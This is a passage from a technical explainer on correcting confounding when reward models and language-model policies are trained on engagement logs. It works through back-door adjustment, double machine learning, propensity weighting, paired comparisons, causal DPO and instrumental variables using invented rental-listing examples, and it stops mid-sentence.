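The theorem assumes that the text contains every common cause of politeness and the outcome. A rental title may not mention the price, so the company would need to hold the recorded price fixed as well. The effect the theorem identifies excludes any influence politeness has through wording that politeness and other properties shape together. It is also an average over only the polite emails, and averaging over a different group can reverse the sign of the effect. In the invented rental log, "affordable" adds an average of about 0.6 points to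 the listings that already carry it, but subtracts an average of 1 point over equal numbers of budget and luxury listings.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, study what happens when the features leave something out. They separate the wording of interest from the rest of the text, which we can call $c$, and define the isolated effect as

$$\tau^*=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim P^*}\big[\mathbb{E}[Y(1,c)-Y(0,c)]\big].$$

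Here 1 and 0 indicate whether the wording of interest is present, and $P^*$ is a chosen distribution for the rest of the text, which is the same on both sides of the comparison. In natural text the rest would differ, because some words tend to occur together. Funny film scripts, for example, are more likely to be optimistic. A company that plans to add the word "affordable" to existing titles needs the isolated effect. If it planned to copy the whole style instead, it could use the natural effect, which includes everything that usually accompanies the word.

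An analyst can't hold the rest of a text, $c$, fixed in every detail, so they replace it with a shorter representation. Anything the representation loses becomes an omitted variable if it affects the outcome and is more common with the wording of interest than without it. Suppose the representation omits whether a title mentions a nearby station, that mentioning one adds 4 percentage points to the booking rate, and that 60% of titles with "affordable" mention one, compared with 20% of otherwise similar titles. The omitted-variable formula gives a bias of $4\times 0.4=1.6$ points, enough to turn a true loss of 1 point into an apparent gain. This confounding can occur even if the company recorded every title in full, because its model discarded part of the title.

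A richer representation loses less information but brings back the overlap problem, and Lin and colleagues measure both sides of this trade-off. Fidelity, $\sigma^2$, is the average squared error when a model predicts the outcome from the wording of interest and the shortened text. Overlap, $\nu^2$, is the average squared weight needed to make the two groups of texts comparable. Smaller is better for both. If half of otherwise similar titles contain the word, $\nu^2$ is 4, but if only one in a hundred does, it is about 101, and a few unusual titles dominate the estimate. The largest possible bias is proportional to $\sigma\nu$, with a multiplier that depends on how much the analyst thinks the lost information could explain. A detailed representation from a language model usually reduces $\sigma$ but increases $\nu$, because it makes the word's presence easier to predict from the rest of the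 text.

Lin and colleagues study data in which readers were assigned texts at random, so the only confounding is between different parts of the text. An engagement log has this confounding too, but it is also confounded by price and other factors outside the text that influence which texts appear.

### Which variables to hold fixed

Holding fixed everything a company records about a listing or post can bias the estimated effect of its text. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) uses seventeen small causal graphs to show that holding a variable fixed can remove bias, leave it unchanged, or create it where there was none.

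The analysis should control for common causes of the text and the outcome, such as price. The company doesn't need to record every cause of bookings, because holding one suitable variable fixed is enough to close a back-door path. Suppose a program writes the titles and receives only the property's type and town. The quality of the furniture may affect bookings and be related to type, but it can be associated with the title only through the type and town, so recording and controlling for those two inputs is enough. For titles that people write, the company would need a record of everything the host knew about the property and its prospects, which no company has. Confounding is therefore considerably easier to control in logs of machine-written text, provided that the company stores the program's inputs and nobody edits the output.

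A company that wants to estimate the total effect of a text should not adjust for mediators, such as page visits. Suppose a better title raises visits from 100 to 150 per thousand searches, and 10% of visitors book under either title. Bookings rise from 10 to 15 per thousand searches, but the two titles will appear equally good among listings with equal numbers of visits. Adjusting for a consequence of the mediator, such as the number of visitors who saved the listing to a wish list, also removes part of the effect.

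Holding fixed a common consequence of the text and the outcome is riskier, because it can make two unrelated things appear related. Suppose half of all titles are catchy, half of all listings are heavily booked, and the two are unrelated. The site features every listing that has a catchy title, many bookings, or both. Out of 400 listings, it then features 300. Half of the 200 with catchy titles are heavily booked, compared with all of the 100 with plain titles, because a listing with a plain title is featured only if it is heavily booked. A company that trained a model on featured listings alone would wrongly conclude that catchy titles reduce bookings.

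Many data-cleaning rules select texts partly for their success, even though the rules are not stated in causal terms. Requiring a minimum number of views, for example, is harmless if views are unrelated to clicks. But if the delivery system shows a text more often once people start clicking on it, the number of views is a consequence of the outcome, and the rule favors texts that got clicks. Cinelli and colleagues class effects of the outcome as bad controls for the same reason.

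Controlling only for variables recorded before anyone wrote the text avoids mediators and effects of the outcome, but these controls can still introduce bias. For example, a site might give a badge to hosts who either reply quickly or live in a popular town. Suppose quick repliers favour a certain style of title but replying quickly doesn't affect bookings, while living in a popular town brings bookings but doesn't affect titles. Among hosts with the badge, those outside the popular towns must all be quick repliers, so the style they favour will be associated with fewer bookings even if the style has no effect on them. Controlling for the badge therefore biases a regression that would be unbiased without it.

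Another poor control is a variable that affects the title but is otherwise unconnected to bookings, such as whether the host joined while the site's form suggested the word "affordable". Controlling for it removes variation in titles that is unrelated to price, so price accounts for more of what remains. Cinelli and colleagues note that in linear models this amplifies any bias already present. Such a variable is more useful as an instrument. Controlling for a variable that affects only bookings, such as the weather at the destination, causes no bias and can make the estimate more precise.

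### Whether popularity is a confounder or a mediator

To apply these rules, the company must know which way the arrows point, and this can be unclear for topic popularity. Editors may write emotional headlines for stories that are already popular, or emotional headlines may make a story popular by leading readers to share it. The following invented log of 100 articles fits both accounts equally well.

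| | Emotional headline | Plain headline | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular topic | 40 articles | 10 articles | 5% |
| Unpopular topic | 10 articles | 40 articles | 2% |

Suppose stories were already popular or unpopular when editors chose the headlines, and editors gave emotional headlines to 80% of the popular stories and 20% of the others. Emotional and plain headlines have the same click-through rate at either level of popularity, so the headline has no effect. Now suppose the headlines came first, and emotional ones made 80% of their stories popular, compared with 20% for plain ones. Emotional headlines have an average click-through rate of 4.4% and plain ones 2.6%, and the headline causes the whole difference of 1.8 percentage points.

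Holding popularity fixed gives the right answer in the first case and the wrong one in the second. More articles in the same proportions would not help to tell the two cases apart. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) makes the general point that mediation and confounding are statistically identical and can be distinguished only on conceptual grounds.

Cintron and Thoemmes (2026), in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class*, count six causal graphs that fit the data equally well when three variables are all related to one another, even if there are no hidden causes. In one of their examples, reversing a single arrow changes the indirect effect, the part that passes through an intermediate variable, from 0.04 to 0.65 without changing the fit. They note that knowing the order of events rules out some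 graphs, and that assuming the random errors don't follow a bell curve can sometimes reveal the direction of an arrow.

For a publisher, the order of events is a more practical guide to which measures of popularity to hold fixed. Searches for a topic the day before publication can't result from the headline, but shares the day after may. If popularity both influences the headline and responds to it, the publisher should hold the earlier measure fixed and leave the later one out. A log that stores one popularity score per story, calculated at the end of the month, mixes the two. It is also unclear whether to hold popularity fixed in one of Loghmani's simulations, where it depends partly on the headline's sentiment.

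Loghmani also could not determine whether the month of publication was purely a confounder in the real headlines from Upworthy, a news site, because click-through rates may have changed when the editorial staff changed. Comparing headlines within a month would still be valid, because a headline can't change the month, so the month can't be a mediator. But if new editors wrote better headlines, subtracting each month's average from the click-through rates without adjusting the texts in the same way would also remove part of the better headlines' effect.

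### Whether the policy sees the price

The effect the company needs to estimate depends on whether the policy's prompt reveals the price. If the prompt contains the price, the policy can choose a different title at each price, so the company needs $\mathbb{E}[Y(t)\mid x,u]$, the average outcome at a given price, and doesn't need to average over prices. If nothing in the prompt reveals the price, the policy must use the same rule for cheap and expensive properties, and the company needs the average from the back-door formula.

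Jin and Syrgkanis draw a similar distinction for choosing between language models. They separate a model's value in a given context, which matters for personal recommendations, from its average value over a population. Only recovering the average requires the additional assumption that the contexts in the experiment are distributed as they are in the target population.

In the invented rental log, "affordable" helps budget listings and hurts luxury ones. A policy that has access to the listing type should use the word only on budget listings, whatever their share of the site. A policy without access to the type should use the word everywhere if budget listings make up more than 75% of the total, and avoid it if they make up less. The word loses 1 point on average when their share is 50%, and gains 0.2 points when it is 80%. A company that trained a policy without access to the type on last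 year's mix of properties might therefore have to retrain it after expanding into cheaper towns, even if guests responded to titles exactly as before.

The two policies also require different kinds of overlap. If a policy takes the price as input, the company needs evidence about a title only at the prices where the policy might use that title. For example, if the policy never uses "affordable" for luxury properties, the log doesn't need to include luxury properties described that way. A policy that doesn't take the price as input will use its titles on properties of every kind, so the company needs evidence about each title at every price that occurs in the context.

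Both policies need the price in the training data, because it influenced the historical titles and bookings whether or not it appears in the policy's prompt. If the company uses a separate reward model, it can give the price to that model and withhold it from the policy. The reward model then scores each new title at the property's actual price, and training averages those scores over the properties in the prompts. Because the policy can't match its titles to prices that aren't in its prompt, this average performs the back-door adjustment, as long as the properties used in training have the same mix of prices as those the policy will serve.

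This separation is harder with direct preference optimisation, because the policy itself supplies the learned reward. Le and colleagues add the confounder to the prompt during training and average the loss over its levels, so the policy learns to write from prompts that include the confounder. If the confounder is price, a company that can't supply the price at deployment would be giving the policy a kind of prompt it wasn't trained on.

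## Correcting the reward when the confounder is recorded

A company that has recorded the confounder, in this case price, can give it to the reward model as an input, subtract its effect from the outcomes, change how much each row counts, or compare only titles that appeared at the same price. All these corrections rely on the four assumptions in the previous section. Some also require a text to have the same effect at every price, which is false in the invented rental log, so the corrections give different answers there. The raw gap in that log was 14.7 points in favour of "affordable", but the true average effect is a loss of 1 point.

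### Adding the confounder as an input

The most direct correction is to train a reward model $r_\phi(x,t,u)$ that reads the confounder along with the context and the text. The regression loss stays the same, but the score now converges on $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid T=t,x,u]$. In the rental log, that means the four booking rates of 31%, 30%, 7% and 10%. A policy that knows the type of property can use these scores as they are. For a policy that doesn't, the company averages them over the types:

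$$\bar r(x,t)=\sum_u p(u\mid x)\,r_\phi(x,t,u).$$

This is the back-door formula with a network in place of a table of averages. It gives titles with the word a score of 19 and titles without it a score of 20, and the difference matches the word's true effect of −1 point.

In practice, a network may not make full use of the new input. Developers usually penalise large weights (regularisation) so that a model doesn't fit noise. The penalty tends to spread the effect of price over every input related to price, including words in the title. In the earlier linear regression, the word's coefficient $\tau$ is −0.44 and the budget type's coefficient $\gamma$ is 21.4. Adding $\lambda(\tau^2+\gamma^2)$ to the mean squared error, with $\lambda=0.01$, lowers $\gamma$ to 19.9 and raises $\tau$ to +0.6. Even this small penalty turns an estimated loss into a gain, although the company recorded the confounder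 and put it in the model. Penalising only $\tau$ avoids most of the problem and gives −0.41.

### Subtracting the confounder's contribution

A company can also clean the outcomes before training begins. Loghmani assumes that each outcome is a sum,

$$y_i=g(t_i,f_i)+h(c_i)+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $g$ is the effect of the text $t_i$ and other features $f_i$, $h$ is the contribution of the recorded confounders $c_i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. A company that knew $h$ could replace each outcome with $y_i-h(c_i)$ and then use any training method, without ever showing the price to the language model. Loghmani's own method, DeconfoundLM, works this way.

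The hard part is estimating $h$. An obvious estimate is the average booking rate of each type, which is 30.8% for budget listings and 9.7% for luxury ones. The table shows what remains after subtracting it. The last column is the word's presence in the title (1 if present, 0 if absent) minus the share of titles of that type that contain it.

| Listings | Number | Booking rate | Rate minus the type's mean | Word minus the type's share |
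|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, with the word | 80 | 31% | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Budget, without it | 20 | 30% | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Luxury, with the word | 10 | 7% | −2.7 | +0.9 |
| Luxury, without it | 90 | 10% | +0.3 | −0.1 |

The adjusted booking rates average −0.12 points for the 90 listings with the word and +0.10 points for the 110 without it. The difference of −0.22 points has the right sign but is much too small in magnitude.

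One reason is that the type means already contain part of the word's effect. Suppose for the moment that the word has the same effect $\tau$ on every listing, let $w$ be the word's 0-or-1 code, and let $e(u)$ be the share of titles of type $u$ that contain it. The mean for type $u$ is then $m(u)=h(u)+\tau e(u)$, and subtracting it leaves

$$y-m(u)=\tau\,\big(w-e(u)\big)+\varepsilon.$$

In budget listings, where 80% of titles contain the word, the subtraction removes 80% of the word's effect along with the effect of price. Comparing titles with and without the word then gives $\tau$ multiplied by the share of the word's variance that the type does not explain. If a share $p$ of titles contain the word, that variance is $p(1-p)$. It is $0.45\times 0.55=0.2475$ over the whole log and averages 0.125 within the types, so the estimate is about half of $\tau$.

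Hosts use "river view" equally often at every price, so this shrinkage leaves its effect unchanged. Words closely tied to price lose most of their effect. A policy trained on these outcomes would therefore give too little weight to the words the company was worried about.

### Adjusting the text as well

The remedy is to subtract the type's average from the text too, and then regress what remains of the outcome on what remains of the text:

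$$\hat\tau=\frac{\sum_i \big(w_i-e(u_i)\big)\big(y_i-m(u_i)\big)}{\sum_i \big(w_i-e(u_i)\big)^2}.$$

The products of the last two columns of the table sum to +16 for budget listings and −27 for luxury ones. The squares of the last column sum to 16 and 9. The estimate is the ratio of the two totals, $-11/25=-0.44$, the same as the coefficient from the long regression.

In 2018, Victor Chernozhukov and six co-authors built a general method on this idea, called double machine learning, which Loghmani lists among the ways to carry out the correction. One model predicts the outcome from the confounders, and another predicts the text from them. Both can be flexible networks, so the company doesn't need to know in advance how price affects bookings. The method also uses cross-fitting, in which the company splits the log into two halves, fits both models on one half, computes the remainders on the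 other, and then swaps the halves. This way, no row's remainder comes from a model that has already fitted that row's noise.

Mistakes in the two models do limited damage because they enter as a product. If the outcome model is wrong by $a(u)$ and the text model by $b(u)$, the error in $\hat\tau$ is roughly

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a(u)\,b(u)]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(w-e(u))^2\big]}.$$

Suppose the predicted booking rates in the rental log are off by 1 percentage point and the predicted shares of titles with the word are off by 5, in the same direction for both types. The estimate then moves by 0.4 percentage points. Halving both errors reduces the shift to 0.1.

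A title has many features besides one word, but a reward model can apply the same correction to its own score. Let $\bar r(u)$ be the average score that the network gives to the logged titles of type $u$. Training then minimises

$$\sum_i\Big(y_i-m(u_i)-\big[r_\phi(t_i)-\bar r(u_i)\big]\Big)^2.$$

This amounts to giving each type its own baseline booking rate, much as Jung and An gave each article its own appeal term. The network then has to predict only the differences in booking rate between titles of the same type.

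Double machine learning gives −0.44 rather than −1 because, like the long regression, it fits a single effect for both listing types. The additive model is wrong for this log because moving from luxury to budget raises the booking rate by 20 points for titles without the word and by 24 points for titles with it, so price has no single contribution $h$. Double machine learning weights the two true effects in proportion to $e(u)(1-e(u))$, which gives 64% to budget listings and 36% to luxury listings.

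The difference can change a decision. On a site where 70% of listings are budget properties, "affordable" would lose 0.2 points on average, but the regression would show a gain of 0.2. Estimating the effect within each type and then averaging the estimates, weighted by each type's actual share, gives the right answer in both cases. Loghmani's formula can account for differences between types if both $g$ and $h$ depend on price. But subtracting $h$ then no longer removes all of price's influence, and the reward model still needs the price as an input.

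### Reweighting by inverse propensity

Weighting leaves the outcomes alone and changes how much each row counts. The propensity of a text is the probability that it appeared in the circumstances, $p(t\mid x,u)$, and each row gets a weight of one divided by its propensity. Writing $\mathbf{1}\{T=t\}$ for a quantity that is 1 in rows with text $t$ and 0 elsewhere,

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{T=t\}\,Y}{p(t\mid x,u)}\;\Big|\;x\right]=\sum_u p(u\mid x)\,\frac{p(t\mid x,u)\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid T=t,x,u]}{p(t\mid x,u)}.$$

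The propensities on the right-hand side cancel, which leaves the back-door formula. To train a reward model this way, the company multiplies each row's squared error by that row's weight.

In the rental log, the word's propensity is 0.8 for budget listings and 0.1 for luxury ones. The 80 budget listings with the word get a weight of 1.25 each and the 10 luxury listings with it get a weight of 10 each, so each group counts as 100 listings. Their weighted average is 19%. The same procedure gives 20% for titles without the word, so the word's estimated effect is −1 percentage point. Weighting doesn't require the word to have the same effect on both types, unlike double machine learning in its simple form.

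This more general method gives a noisier estimate, because ten luxury listings now count as much as eighty budget ones. If one of the ten has a booking rate 10 points higher than usual, the weighted average rises by 0.5 points, compared with 0.11 for the unweighted average. Analysts often cap large weights to reduce this noise, but capping brings back some of the confounding. With a cap of 5, the ten luxury listings with the word would count as only fifty. The average for titles with the word would rise to 23%, and the estimated effect would be a 3-point gain.

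Weighting is harder for whole texts than for a single word, because the probability of a text is a product over all its words. A company could train one language model to predict titles from context alone and another to predict them from context and price, then weight each row by the ratio $p(t\mid x)/p(t\mid x,u)$. If knowing the price makes every word of a title 20% more likely, the weight changes by a factor of about 6 for a ten-word title. For a 200-word description, the factor is more than $10^{15}$, and a few rows would dominate the estimate. Doubly robust estimators, which Lin and colleagues use together with randomised data, add outcome predictions to make weighting less fragile.

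### Comparing texts that share a context

The last correction needs no estimate of the confounder's effect at all. Suppose that the odds of a booking are $e^{\,r(t)+h(u)}$, so that the title and the price each multiply the odds by some factor. Take two titles at the same price, and keep the pair only if guests booked exactly one of the two listings. The probability that it was the one with title $t_1$ is

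$$\frac{e^{\,r(t_1)+h(u)}}{e^{\,r(t_1)+h(u)}+e^{\,r(t_2)+h(u)}}=\sigma\big(r(t_1)-r(t_2)\big).$$

The factor $e^{h(u)}$ appears in every term and cancels, leaving the Bradley–Terry model. The company only has to know which titles shared a context, not what in that context mattered. Pairing therefore also removes the influence of unrecorded shared factors, provided they multiply the odds for each title in the context by the same amount.

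If the two titles appeared at different prices, the probability is instead

$$\sigma\big(r(t_1)-r(t_2)+h(u_1)-h(u_2)\big),$$

and a reward model that sees only the titles will attribute the difference in price to the wording. When the invented company paired listings without regard to type, "affordable" won 71% of the pairs. Suppose it now pairs every listing that has the word with every listing of the same type that lacks it. There are 1,600 budget pairs and 900 luxury pairs. Among those with exactly one booking, the word wins 51% of the budget pairs and 40% of the luxury ones, or 49% overall, close to the 48% that randomised titles would give.

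Averaged over all 2,500 pairs, the difference in booking rates is −0.44 points, the same as in double machine learning. The two agree because the number of pairs each type supplies is also proportional to $e(u)(1-e(u))$. A type in which every title has the word, or none does, supplies no pairs, so pairing drops the contexts without overlap, and this omission can't be seen in the result.

Pairing does not remove confounders that differ within a pair. Two titles for the same property may have appeared in different seasons or at different positions in the search results, and two answers to the same forum question may have been posted on different days. In Academia Stack Exchange data, where posts from Mondays tend to get more votes, Loghmani counted the pairs with exactly one Monday answer. The Monday answer won in 958 pairs and lost in 887. The gap is small, and even if all the pairs were independent,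 chance alone would produce one this large about one time in ten. When a company has recorded such a factor, it can combine methods, for example by pairing answers within a question and giving the reward model the posting day as an input.

### Building the adjustment into the preference loss

In Causal Direct Preference Optimization (Findings of EACL, March 2026), Le and colleagues try to bring back-door adjustment into DPO. Besides the Reddit data, they used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations with human preferences. In HH-RLHF, the confounder is the task people were given. Some were told to ask for help and others to probe for unsafe behaviour, and the task influenced both the prompts they wrote and the standard annotators used to judge the replies.

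With each level of the confounder inserted into the prompt in turn, the averaged loss is

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,t_w,t_l)}\,\mathbb{E}_{u\sim p(u)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(t_w\mid x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t_w\mid x,u)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(t_l\mid x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t_l\mid x,u)}\right)\right].$$

The normalising factor still cancels, because both replies in a pair share the same $x$ and $u$. Training time grows in proportion to the number of levels. Le and colleagues used both levels for HH-RLHF and sampled 4 of the 18 forums for the Reddit data. Accuracy was similar whether they sampled 2, 4 or 6 forums.

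The back-door formula requires the preference at each level of the confounder, which the model has to learn from the pairs recorded at that level. The published algorithm instead keeps the recorded winner fixed while varying the level. Suppose readers of one forum prefer the longer of two answers 90% of the time and readers of another forum 30% of the time, and that 80% of such questions come from the first forum. The longer answer wins 78% of the time in the log, but only 60% if both forums count equally. Because the algorithm attaches both forum names to every pair, regardless of where the vote took place, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 78% under either name. Averaging the two predictions then gives 78% again. To obtain 60%, the algorithm would have to train on each vote with only its own forum's name and average the two predictions afterwards.

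The experiments compared the causal method with DPO and with β-DPO, a variant that adjusts the drift penalty from batch to batch, on three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. One measure was how often the learned reward ranked the preferred reply higher in held-out pairs. On the Reddit data, the causal method was right 64% of the time for all three models, compared with 59% to 61% for DPO. On HH-RLHF, it was right 58% to 63% of the time, compared with 57% to 60% for DPO. These accuracies are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each test used 256 pairs. If so, each figure has a margin of error of about ±6 points, and the gains on HH-RLHF, at most 2.7 points, could easily be noise.

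A larger language model also judged whether each trained model's reply was better than the preferred reply in the dataset. The causal version won most often in five of six comparisons, mostly by small margins. The exception was the largest model on HH-RLHF, where the causal version won 57.5% of the time, against 58.2% for DPO and 59.9% for β-DPO. With a different judge, it came first there too, at 58.3% against 56.6% for DPO and 58.0% for β-DPO, so the ranking depends partly on the judge.

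Neither measure tests whether the method removes confounding. The held-out preferences come from the same confounded process as the training data, so a model that predicts them better may have learned the confounded pattern more accurately. In the example of the two forums, a correctly adjusted prediction of 60% would fit new votes worse than the unadjusted 78%. The improvements may be real, but they could also come from training on several versions of each prompt.

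### Weighting by the chance of feedback

*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a way to train reward models on clicks, copies and upvotes. It uses propensity weights, but the propensity is the probability that a user gives feedback on a reply, not the probability that a particular text appeared. The method mainly addresses selective feedback and noise, and does not correct for a factor like price. In the booking data, for example, the company observes whether every visit led to a booking, so the probability of feedback is 1 in every row, all weights are equal, and "affordable" keeps its false advantage of 14.7 points.

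The weights do help when some kinds of reply attract more feedback than others. Suppose half of a chatbot's replies contain code and half are casual conversation, and users react to 20% of the code replies and 2% of the conversational ones. Code replies then receive 91% of the feedback, so a reward model trained on it would learn mostly about code. Weighting feedback on code replies by 5 and feedback on conversational replies by 50 restores the original balance.

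A propensity that depends only on the reply can't correct for the fact that users' reactions depend on how much they liked it. If half of readers like a reply, and 30% of them react to it, compared with 10% of the other readers, then 75% of the reactions are positive. Every reaction to that reply has the same propensity, 20%, so weighting leaves the positive share at 75% instead of correcting it to 50%.

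Wang, Pan and colleagues handle noise by adding a loss that models how errors arise. Such corrections are simple in principle if the error rates are known. Suppose 20% of users who like a reply press thumbs-down by mistake and 10% of those who dislike it press thumbs-up. If 45% of the recorded votes are positive, the true share $p$ of users who like the reply must satisfy $0.8p+0.1(1-p)=0.45$, which gives 50%.

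The paper reports that models trained with its rewards improved by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two tests of how safely a model handles harmful requests. These gains are valuable for safety training, but they don't show whether the method can identify which wording causes engagement.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same group, compares weighting methods in more detail. It uses three datasets with known ratings and simulates users who copy a reply only if they both like it and feel inclined to act. The table gives the share of the variation in the true ratings that each reward model explained.

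| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating silence as dislike | 12% | 15% | 55% |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 6% | 15% | 59% |
| Doubly robust estimation | 10% | 23% | 50% |
| Estimating satisfaction among silent users | 31% | 52% | 79% |

Plain weighting hardly helped, and it made results worse on HelpSteer, because it still counted satisfied users who stayed silent as dissatisfied. The last row shows the new method, which estimates how likely each silent user is to have been satisfied. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes these estimates are correct, but a log of copies alone isn't enough to ensure that. A copy rate of 20% could mean that 80% of users were satisfied and a quarter of those copied the reply, or that 40% were satisfied and half of those copied it. The simulations show that the method can work well, but results on a real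 log will depend on how well the networks separate satisfaction from the inclination to act.

### Why price is different from length

Several other methods that their developers call causal aim instead to keep a feature from affecting the reward. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) try to stop reward models from favouring long or flattering replies. According to Loghmani, their training keeps the predicted reward the same when an irrelevant variable changes. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) add training examples that teach the reward model to disregard features such as length and formatting.

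Loghmani writes the assumption behind this kind of method as $f(F,C)=f(F)$, where $F$ stands for the meaningful features and $C$ for the variables to ignore. This means the true reward doesn't depend on $C$. Loghmani objects that this is too restrictive for business data, because price, season and the make-up of the audience do affect outcomes. A correction should therefore account for their influence.

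One way to make a reward ignore price is to require the same average score for budget and luxury titles, but this can also remove real effects of wording. In the rental log, suppose the score depends only on whether a title contains "affordable", and the word adds $\tau$ points. Budget titles then average $0.8\tau$ and luxury titles $0.1\tau$, so the averages are equal only if $\tau$ is zero. The requirement would remove the false gain of 14.7 points, but also the real gain of 1 point on budget listings and the real loss of 3 points on luxury ones.

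*Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) uses the back-door formula to remove the effect of a text feature from the reward given by models that score steps of reasoning. The confounder $Z$ is that feature of the reasoning text. The method averages the predicted reward with the feature present and with it absent, giving each case a weight of one half whether or not the text has the feature, so the adjusted score no longer depends on it. Averaging over price, by contrast, keeps the effect of the title at each price. If the rental company treated the word "affordable" as $Z$, the formula would set the word's effect to zero.

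Ignoring a feature can still be the right choice. Annotators who prefer long replies are responding to length itself, so its effect on their ratings may be causal. A company may still not want longer replies, but that is a judgement about the goal rather than a correction for confounding. The same company might want to keep the effect of length for titles, because it wants a shorter title if that brings in more bookings.

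## When the confounder is not recorded

A company cannot adjust for a confounder it never measured. Guests may choose a property for its style or reputation, which the log doesn't contain, and the hosts of such properties may also write different titles. The company can look for variation in titles unrelated to the hidden factor, run an experiment alongside the log, or work out how wrong the learned reward could be.

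### Using an instrument to measure the effect of price

An instrument is a variable that shifts a factor of interest, is unrelated to the hidden causes of the outcome, and affects the outcome only through that factor. Economists often need one to study prices. The usual reason, according to *Properties of instrumental variables estimation in logit-based demand models*, is that style, prestige or reputation can raise both a product's price and the demand for it. Comparing sales at different prices then understates how much buyers dislike paying more. The teaching notes *IV Examples* use rainfall in dairy regions as an instrument for the price of butter. Too little rain reduces grazing and therefore butter production, which raises prices, but it plausibly doesn't affect demand for butter in any other way.

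A rental company that wants to subtract the contribution of price from its bookings has the same difficulty. Suppose laundry costs rise in half of its towns for reasons unrelated to tourism. In this invented log, the four groups are the same size, and the company has no record of which properties are attractive.

| | Laundry costs unchanged | Laundry costs higher |
|---|---|---|
| Plain properties | $100, 20% booked | $110, 18% booked |
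| Attractive properties | $120, 21% booked | $130, 19% booked |

Within each row, each extra dollar in price lowers the booking rate by 0.2 points. But a regression of bookings on price over all four groups gives a slope of exactly zero, because attractive properties cost more and still fill up. A company using this regression would make no correction for price, and cheap-sounding titles would keep all of their undeserved credit.

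Let $z$ be 1 where laundry costs rose and 0 elsewhere, let $p$ be the price, and let $q$ be the hidden contribution of attractiveness, so that $y=a+\alpha p+q+\varepsilon$. Two-stage least squares first predicts the price from the instrument alone, which gives \$110 where $z=0$ and \$120 where $z=1$. It then regresses bookings on the predicted price. The average booking rates are 20.5% and 18.5%, so a \$10 increase costs 2 points, and the estimate is the correct −0.2. With a single instrument, the two stages reduce to a ratio:

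$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z,y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(z,p)}.$$

To see why this works, expand the numerator:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z,y)=\alpha\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,p)+\mathrm{Cov}(z,\,q+\varepsilon).$$

The last term is zero if the instrument is unrelated to the hidden causes of bookings and affects bookings only through price. The company can check that laundry costs move prices, but not that the last term is zero, because $q$ is hidden.

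When an instrument is weak, even small violations of its assumptions can bias the estimate substantially. Suppose the towns with higher laundry costs also had slightly worse weather, which lowered bookings by half a point. The estimate would move from −0.2 to −0.25. If laundry costs had raised prices by only \$1, the same weather would have moved it to −0.7.

Even a perfect instrument for price corrects only for price. After the company subtracts price's true contribution, attractive properties still have a booking rate 5 points higher than plain ones. If the hosts of attractive properties favour certain words, the reward model will attribute the 5 points to those words. Loghmani's DeconfoundLM likewise uses its instrument only to estimate the contribution of a recorded confounder.

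### Why text rarely has a valid instrument

To avoid the hidden factor entirely, the company would need an instrument for the title. One candidate is a form that suggests the word "affordable" to a random half of new hosts. Suppose the suggestion raises the share of hosts who use the word from 40% to 60% and lowers the average booking rate by 0.2 points. Dividing the change in booking rate (−0.2 points) by the change in share (0.2) gives an effect of −1 point for each title that gained the word.

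This is valid only if the suggestion changes nothing else that matters to guests. But a host who accepts it may also mention a discount, drop a phrase about the view, or cut the price to match the title, and the ratio then includes the effects of those changes in the estimate for one word. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) notes that changing one feature of a text can also change its topic and meaning. The estimate also applies only to hosts who changed their titles because of the suggestion. In the earlier invented log, a suggestion that only budget hosts followed would give an estimate of +1, although the average effect is −1.

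Researchers have also used the text itself as an instrument. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers the effect of a feature that readers notice, such as a politician's military service in a biography. The feature's presence in the text serves as an instrument for whether a reader perceives it. The paper notes that the exclusion condition may fail, since a reader can respond to wording without noticing it.

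A further difficulty is the number of features in a text. Lin, Lan and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression*, obtain the effects $\theta$ by solving

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Z\,(Y-\theta^{\top}D)\big]=0,$$

where $Z$ lists the instruments, $D$ lists the features of the treatment, and all variables have mean zero. Each instrument supplies one equation and each feature adds one unknown, so a single suggestion on a form can't separate the effects of ten features. Analysts therefore tend to compress the text into a few numbers first. If the suggestion increased mentions of discounts as well as the word "affordable", and the compression kept only the word, the instrument would affect bookings through something outside $D$. Compression can thus invalidate an instrument that was valid for the full text.

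Lin, Lan and Syrgkanis use the instruments to choose how to compress the treatment. In the linear case, they regress the treatment on the instruments, keep only the directions in which the instruments move it, and estimate effects along those directions. They prove that moving along the estimated direction improves the average outcome if there are at least as many instruments as hidden dimensions for them to move. In a simulation, their method raised outcomes, while compressing without regard to the instruments produced worse ones. The method provides no information about changes the instruments never caused. For example, with two random suggestions, a company could learn about at most two directions of change in its titles, although a language model can vary them in thousands of ways.

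### Combining a log with randomised texts

If chance decides which text each reader sees, the company no longer needs to find an instrument. Lin and colleagues, whose 2024 paper treats fine-tuning as a causal problem, propose two training methods that use such data. They define the value of a policy $\pi$ as the average outcome if random people read random texts from it. Leaving out the context, as they do,

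$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\pi}\big[g(t)\big],\qquad g(t)=\mathbb{E}[Y(t)].$$

Suppose an experiment showed text $t$ with probability $p_R(t)$ and recorded $n$ texts with their outcomes. Causal preference optimisation, or CPO, adjusts the policy to maximise the importance-weighted estimate

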